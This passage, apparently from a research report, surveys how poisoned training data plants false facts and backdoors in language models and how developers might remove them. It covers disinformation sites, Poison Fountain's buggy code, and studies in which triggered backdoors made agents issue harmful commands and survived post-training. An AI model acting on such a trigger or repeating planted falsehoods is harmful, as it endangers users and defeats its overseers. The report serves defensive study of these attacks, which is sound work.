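Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a website, supposedly run by an American think tank, that published a hundred reports in nine days, 73 of them within two days. According to a researcher quoted there, an advertising firm paid by the Israeli government through subcontractors created the site to influence chatbots. The article warns that such text ends up in training data, but it reports no test of a model's answers. Because the reports appeared so close together, a tester would at least have a clear date for comparing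 model versions.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, was designed to target AI training. It gives website owners links to hide in their pages, which lead web crawlers to a practically endless supply of poisoned data. A participant told *The Register* that the data consists of code with logic errors and other bugs (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). The project's members say on its website that they want to damage AI systems because they consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity.

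It is not known how many sites joined, how much of the code got through developers' filters, or whether it made any model worse. Turning search off would not help much, because the project isn't spreading one false answer that a tester could ask about. A developer would have to find the code in the corpus and compare models trained with and without it. The 250-document result is a poor guide to the outcome, because buggy code competes with a large amount of working code.

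### The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy"

The clearest effect on trained weights came from an accidental phrase, "vegetative electron microscopy," which doesn't name a real laboratory technique. Scanning software apparently created it by joining "vegetative" in one column of a 1950s paper on bacteria to "electron" in the next. The phrase also appeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through a translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

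Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, gave language models excerpts from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently completed them with the nonsense phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. In a test of GPT-3.5, the 17 most probable completions all contained it. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

GPT-3 had no web search and received no text except the excerpts, so the phrase must have come from its weights. The phrase is also too odd to be a likely guess. But the completions do not show that the model would describe the technique as real, because it could simply be reproducing text from a badly scanned page. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* therefore goes further than this test supports.

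The source of the phrase is less certain. Snoswell and colleagues compared what they knew about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely route. But the largest GPT-3 model has over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, so it might have memorized a rare phrase that GPT-2 would not have retained. GPT-3 could also have learned the phrase from the scans, the Iranian papers or both, since all of them predate the model.

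OpenAI has not published GPT-3's training corpus, so outsiders cannot search it for the phrase. Researchers could instead take an open corpus drawn from Common Crawl, find every page with the phrase, and train one small model with those pages and another without them. They would then give both models the same excerpts. If only the first model completed the excerpts with the phrase, the result would show that such pages can cause the error, but not which pages caused it in GPT-3.

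## Removing a falsehood after training

Suppose tests with search turned off show that a model learned the bridge's false date, 1931, from its training text. The developer can choose among six repairs, which differ greatly in cost.

| Repair | How it works | Main cost | Sign that it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary post-training | Turns the model into an assistant, usually with examples that never mention the bridge | Nothing extra | The assistant still prefers 1931 |
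| Further clean training | Continues training on text without the false date | Computing time and perhaps some older knowledge | 1931 stays about as probable as before |
| Training on the correct fact | Adds many statements that the bridge opened in 1913 | Little computing, but someone must know the right year | The model answers 1913 but gets related decisions wrong |
| Editing or unlearning | Alters weights to replace one fact or undo the effect of known pages | Little computing, but a risk to other knowledge | 1931 returns in other contexts, or other answers get worse |
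| Good documents at question time | Puts a reliable page in the prompt | A search for every question | 1931 returns when the page is missing |
| Retraining without the poison | Builds a new model from a cleaned corpus | The full cost of training | The new model also answers 1931 |

### What ordinary post-training leaves

Zhang and colleagues poisoned models with biased product comparisons and false factual comparisons. They then fine-tuned the models on helpful conversations and safe responses, and ran preference training on the same data. Clean models received the same post-training. Afterwards, the poisoned models still favoured the planted answer more often than the clean ones did, for both products and facts. We cannot tell how much of the original effect was left, because there are no comparable measurements from before post-training.

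Post-training largely defeated one of their backdoors, which was meant to make models comply with harmful requests. Models with this backdoor were not consistently less safe than clean ones, even when the trigger was present, though the trigger often made their replies incoherent. Safety training includes many examples of refusing harmful requests, which directly counter what the backdoor teaches, but ordinary post-training has no examples that counter the falsehood about the bridge.

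Graf and colleagues measured their models before and after post-training, which was a single round of supervised fine-tuning on chat and safety examples. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the poisoned models preferred the chosen company than clean models of the same size did.

| Parameters | 0.1% poison, before | 0.1% poison, after | 0.001% poison, before | 0.001% poison, after |
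|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 11.2 | 2.3 |

At the higher poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the largest about 14%. The largest model ended up with nearly the same small shift at both rates, although one version had trained on 100 times as much poison. With only 20 test questions for each of three pairs of companies, a shift of two or three points could be due to chance.

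Fine-tuning may have removed less than these figures suggest. Graf and colleagues tested each model in the format of its poison before fine-tuning but in the assistant's chat format afterwards, so some of the drop from 19.0 to 2.6 points could come from the change of format. Testing the fine-tuned models in the original format would show whether the preference was gone or just harder to bring out.

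### Whether larger models keep more of the poison

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result on model size, with a backdoor that worked more often in larger models. The researchers, from Berkeley, Illinois, Anthropic and elsewhere, pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. Poisoned pretraining text made the agents issue a harmful command when a trigger appeared. This backdoor survived clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

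The amount of poison doesn't explain the conflict. Hu and colleagues trained all three model sizes on the same amount of text, so at a given poison rate every model received the same amount of poison. In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, the largest model received 20 times as much poison as the smallest but kept less of its effect. The number of post-training stages doesn't explain the conflict either, since the backdoor survived three stages while the company preference mostly disappeared after one.

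The two studies also measured success differently. Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities of two answers. Hu and colleagues' main measure counted a success if at least one of 32 attempts at the same task produced the harmful command. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^{32}$$

A backdoor that works in 1% of attempts would score about 28% on this measure, and one that works in 5% would score about 81%. The measure makes sense for assessing the risk from an agent that meets the trigger many times, but its scores look much higher than those for single answers. The measure can also exaggerate differences between model sizes, but it is less likely to explain why success rose with size at all, because Hu and colleagues used it for every model.

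The trigger is a more plausible explanation. Ordinary post-training examples don't contain it, so they don't train the model to respond to it differently. A preference between companies has no trigger, so fine-tuning on all kinds of questions may disturb it. Fine-tuning can also make a backdoor easier to see. Hu and colleagues found little sign of their backdoor right after pretraining, when the models had not yet learned the chat format used in the test. The backdoor appeared after clean fine-tuning taught them the format.

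However, a trigger does not guarantee that the poisoning will survive, as Zhang and colleagues' failed backdoor shows. They also found that larger models were more vulnerable to a backdoor that made them repeat private text from the prompt, but model size had no clear effect on the other attacks.

The conflict may also be smaller than it looks, because the two studies mostly tested models of different sizes. In the range where they overlap, Graf and colleagues' model with 1.3 billion parameters kept a slightly larger shift than the one with 709 million at all three poison rates, though the differences are small enough to be chance. To settle the question, researchers could plant a company preference and a backdoor in the same models, give them the same post-training and measure both in single answers.

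In tests on software agents, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Hu et al., 2026) found that clean fine-tuning greatly weakened a backdoor, but that later reinforcement learning could preserve what was left and sometimes strengthened it. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, which does not require finding the trigger.

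The bridge's false date needs no trigger, so the company preferences are the closer comparison. Those preferences were opinions, but Zhang and colleagues planted false factual comparisons that still had a measurable effect after two rounds of post-training. A developer should not assume that turning a model into an assistant will correct the date.

### Further training on clean text

Training on enough other text may make the model forget the bridge's false date, 1931. The loss on unrelated text contains no term for that date, so any forgetting is a side effect of changes to parameters that many facts share. Invented facts faded this way in experiments by Chang and colleagues, but other planted falsehoods have lasted.

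Tian and Rizoiu taught a Qwen model false capitals, then trained it for another 2,048 updates on geography statements that left out the affected countries. Before this extra training, the model began its answer with the false capital for 121 of 165 prompts. Afterwards it did so for 146, and the number rose in all three runs. The extra statements may have made the model more likely to answer with a city name without changing which city it favored.

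A Llama and a Gemma model were also trained on fresh background text, in one run each. Both got better at predicting text they had not seen, but when asked for a sentence, the Llama model still named the false capital for 11 of 12 countries and the Gemma model for all 12. Lower loss on new text is therefore not evidence that a falsehood is gone, and developers have to test for the falsehood itself.

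Further training on accurate text about the same general subject may not remove a falsehood. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* describes an attempt to repair a 4-billion-parameter model whose training data had been 0.1% harmful. Daniel Alber and colleagues fine-tuned it on 16,407 medical questions and answers, going through the whole set ten times, and found no significant reduction in harmful content. The questions covered many medical topics, and the supplement does not report how many of the answers contradicted the planted claims.

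### Training on the correct fact

A developer can directly raise the probability of the right answer by training the model on statements that the bridge opened in 1913. This takes little computing, but the developer has to know which claim is false and what the truth is. Tian and Rizoiu found that this kind of training can repair a model's answers while severely damaging the decisions based on them.

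Each run used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 11 capitals. The poisoned version of the model trained on false statements about those capitals in place of all the true ones, while a clean version trained on the true statements. Both then received 2,048 updates on text with the true capitals.

After the correction, the poisoned models preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct probes. But in "Guess the Capital", the game that uses a model's yes-or-no answers to pick one of eight city cards, they reached the true card only 10.8% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random picks. Clean models that had received the same correction scored 88.4%. Before the correction, the poisoned models had scored between 81.1% and 93.5% on the game.

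The models chose the false capitals on only 25 of 825 boards, so they had not gone back to them. On 696 boards, they preferred the true capital in all five direct probes but still ended up with the wrong card. Their yes-or-no answers had become almost useless, because they answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was correct and 49.0% of the questions where it was wrong.

To separate the effect of the correction from that of extra training, Tian and Rizoiu also gave copies of both versions the same amount of training on text that left out the affected countries. With $G$ for accuracy in the game, $P$ for models with a poisoned history and $A$ for clean ones, they calculated:

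$$\Delta = \bigl(G_P^{\text{correction}} - G_P^{\text{other text}}\bigr) - \bigl(G_A^{\text{correction}} - G_A^{\text{other text}}\bigr)$$

A negative result means that correction harmed poisoned models more than clean ones. The three runs gave −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 percentage points.

This result comes from one model and three runs. Tian and Rizoiu planned to test nine combinations of three models and three kinds of fact, but dropped six before any poisoning because the clean models played the game too badly. In two of the remaining three, at least one clean model also fell below the required score after correction, so the losses there can't be attributed to poisoning. The collapse may be specific to this model or training method, and nobody has explained why it happened.

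Replacing every true statement is also an unusually severe form of poisoning. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu kept the true statements and added false ones beside them, which is closer to what happens in a web corpus. After correction, the models preferred the true capital in 98.8% of direct probes, and their accuracy in the game fell from 88.8% to 82.7%. Some clean models also lost accuracy, so it is unclear whether the poisoning caused any of this drop.

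The falsehood still left a trace in these models. In the corrected poisoned models, the true capital was typically 90 to 170 times as probable per token as the false one. In clean models given the same correction, it was more than 400,000 times as probable. When told to use the false capital, the poisoned models did so on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for the clean models.

Corrections can last through further training. After correction, the Llama and Gemma models described all 12 capitals truthfully. After training on another 512,000 tokens that did not mention the affected countries, neither model gave a false capital in 48 probes. Each result comes from a single run.

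In the one small test of adding practice at using the corrected fact, the model did worse than with correction alone. Tian and Rizoiu combined correction with invented decision exercises for a Gemma model, then scored it on 24 cases that required both correct facts and a reliable decision. It got three fully right, compared with seven after correction alone. A clean model also did badly after the same training, so the exercises themselves may have been the problem.

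In the bridge example, the developer should check the model's decisions as well as the year. If a clean copy of the model exists, the developer should apply the same correction to that copy and compare the results.

### Editing a single fact

Model editing changes selected weights so that the model gives a new answer about a particular subject. A developer could use it to replace 1931 with 1913 without training on thousands of documents. The experiments here inserted false facts instead of correcting them, but a correction would use the same kind of change.

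An edit may be too narrow, as Slocum and colleagues found with AlphaEdit. For example, an edited model might answer 1913 but still write that soldiers had to take the ferry in 1916.

An edit may also spread too far. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes a model whose weights researchers altered to associate aspirin with treating cancer. The altered model wrote more often about genes, cells and chemotherapy. Across the test set, its free text about the altered facts also became more similar to the false statements. That similarity is weaker evidence than a test of whether the model can reason correctly from the new claim, because a model can mention cancer more often without doing so. Still, a developer who edits the bridge's date should check that the dates of nearby bridges haven't changed.

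### Unlearning known poison

Unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular training texts. Ideally, the result would be equivalent to a model trained from scratch without those texts, according to *Delta-Influence* (2024). A common method reverses ordinary training. Where training lowers the loss on a text, unlearning raises it:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha \sum_{d \in B_t} \nabla_\theta\, \text{loss}(d; \theta_t)$$

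$B_t$ is a batch of known poison, $\alpha$ sets the size of the step, and $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The loss has no maximum, so raising it has no natural stopping point, and continuing too long can damage everything else the model learned.

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applies the method to models that summarise text and includes a rule for stopping. The process runs for at most 50 steps, each a tenth of the size used in fine-tuning. After every ten steps, a program tests the model on 500 clean examples and restores the last saved version if the score has fallen below 95% of the original. With about 1,000 poisoned examples, the process takes 30 to 40 minutes on one GPU and hardly affects the quality of clean summaries.

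The method relies on the poisoned examples being distinct enough that raising the loss on them barely affects clean text. The bridge example may not be distinct enough, because "The stone bridge opened to traffic in 1931" is ordinary English except for the year. Raising the loss on the whole sentence would also make its harmless words less probable. The developer could raise the loss on the year alone, but that would not teach the model the correct year, 1913, and the probability could just as well move to 1932.

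Poisoned data is also surprisingly hard to unlearn, even once it has been identified. A model can stop reproducing a poisoned text and still show the behaviour it learned from it. Pawelczyk and colleagues reported this difficulty in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. According to *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the word "unlearning", the team gave unlearning methods only poisoned samples to remove, then checked whether the planted behaviour was gone. The methods often failed, across several kinds of attack and model.

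Later work has had some success. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on an image classifier with two kinds of poisoning, wrong labels and a backdoor, and found that the results varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. When the number of wrongly labelled images rose from 2,500 to 5,000, one unlearning method could no longer preserve the classifier's accuracy. This work doesn't show how well unlearning would remove a false date from a language model.

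Developers also rarely know which examples are poisoned in full. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) presents a method for cases where developers have found only some of the poisoned data. The method improved the removal of triggers and reduced the average loss of accuracy to 1.41%, from 5.68% with an earlier method. In a backdoor attack, the known and unknown examples share a trigger, so removing its effect can deal with both. But differently worded pages that date the bridge to 1931 share only the claim itself.

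Small losses add up if a developer repeats the process for every new falsehood. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, gives the example of a model that loses 3% of its usefulness each time. After 20 rounds, the share left would be:

$$0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$$

The model would have lost almost half its usefulness. The developer could instead start from the original model each time and unlearn the whole list at once. According to the survey, someone could also put harmful data into a removal request. For example, if a developer let the public report false pages, somebody could report the pages that correctly give 1913. The survey does not establish whether later post-training would undo the unlearning.

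### Supplying a reliable document

A system can retrieve a page from a reliable source when someone asks about the bridge. This is quick to set up and easy to update, and it doesn't require finding the training pages that caused the error. However, the system has to find the right document for every question, and its search results may include false pages.

Alber and colleagues tried retrieval on a 4-billion-parameter model trained on data with a poison rate of 0.001%. For each test prompt, a program searched more than 23 million PubMed abstracts and placed the closest match in front of the prompt. They also tried instructing the model to follow the best medical evidence and avoid harmful answers. Neither measure significantly reduced the share of harmful passages.

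The models in these experiments were not instruction-tuned, so they had not learned to follow instructions or make good use of supplied documents. Given an instruction about good medical practice, such a model mainly continues it like any other text. According to the supplement, results may differ for instruction-tuned models, so the failure is weak evidence about modern assistants.

The tests could also have missed a useful improvement, because only about 7% of this model's answers contained incorrect information before any repair. If reviewers had judged 500 passages with a repair and 500 without it, a drop from 7% would have been statistically significant only if it reached about 4.5%. The supplement does not list the rates for each repair, so a modest benefit remains possible.

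The program may also have found the wrong documents. It retrieved only nine different abstracts, and it chose them for their similarity to the short test prompts. An abstract can be about the right treatment without contradicting the false claim.

Tian and Rizoiu had better results when they gave models trained on the false bushfire posts a correct account of the legal categories, without any numbers. None of 12 answers then included the claim that police had arrested people for arson, but three still gave a wrong number of charges, and one added made-up legal categories. When prompts included the correct number, the models preferred it in every comparison.

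A correct fact in the prompt can improve decisions too. In a small test on one of the corrected models, stating the true capital raised the number of correct games from 43 to 55 out of 55. An irrelevant fact raised it only to 44, so the improvement came from the fact's content, not just the longer prompt. But stating the true capital did not improve the labels models wrote in a separate task, where 33 of 77 were correct with or without it.

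In these experiments, the model received the right fact every time, but a real search can miss it. If the system finds no page about the bridge, the model may again give the false date, 1931. The same may happen when the model writes a history of the valley and the system searches only for the valley's name. Retrieval is therefore a good way to limit the harm quickly, but it leaves the false date in the model's weights.

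### Retraining without the poison

Retraining from scratch is the most thorough repair, because the new model is never trained on the pages the developer removed. For a large model, retraining is usually far too expensive to fix one error.

Graf and colleagues needed about nine hours on four machines with H100 GPUs to train their largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, on about 52 billion tokens. The cost of training grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters and 22 trillion training tokens would need:

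$$\frac{70}{1.3} \times \frac{22{,}000}{52} \approx 23{,}000$$

times as much computing. On the same four machines, that would take over 23 years. Large developers have many more machines, but they would still have to pay for the same amount of computing.

A falsehood that entered late in training can take much less retraining to remove. If a hospital's model picked up a false claim from the hospital's own documents during continued pretraining, the hospital can return to the version from before that stage, remove the documents and repeat only that stage. Developers of larger models should therefore save versions between stages. Saved versions don't help if the false pages were scattered throughout pretraining.

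Even full retraining fails if enough poison stays in the corpus. Schoepf and Foster point out that the poison nobody identified can put the trigger back into the new model. The same applies to a falsehood. In the earlier example of forty pages that give 1931 and two that give 1913, removing $k$ of the false pages leaves the false year with a rough probability of:

$$\frac{40 - k}{42 - k}$$

Removing 30 of the 40 pages that give the false year lowers the probability of that answer only from 95% to 83%. The developer would have to remove 39 of them before 1913 became the more probable answer. The corpus would then contain so few pages about the bridge that the model might not learn either year.

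A partial clean-up may work better against a backdoor. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough but 100 were not, so removing 150 of them could have stopped the attack. For the bridge, adding accurate pages would be easier than finding the last few false ones. Adding 40 differently worded pages that give 1913 and removing 30 false ones would lower the probability of 1931 to 10 in 52, or about 19%.

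Most developers will train a new model eventually, so they can correct the corpus now and use retrieval to limit the harm until then. They should also keep the questions that exposed the error, because the false pages are probably still online and the next crawl could collect them again.
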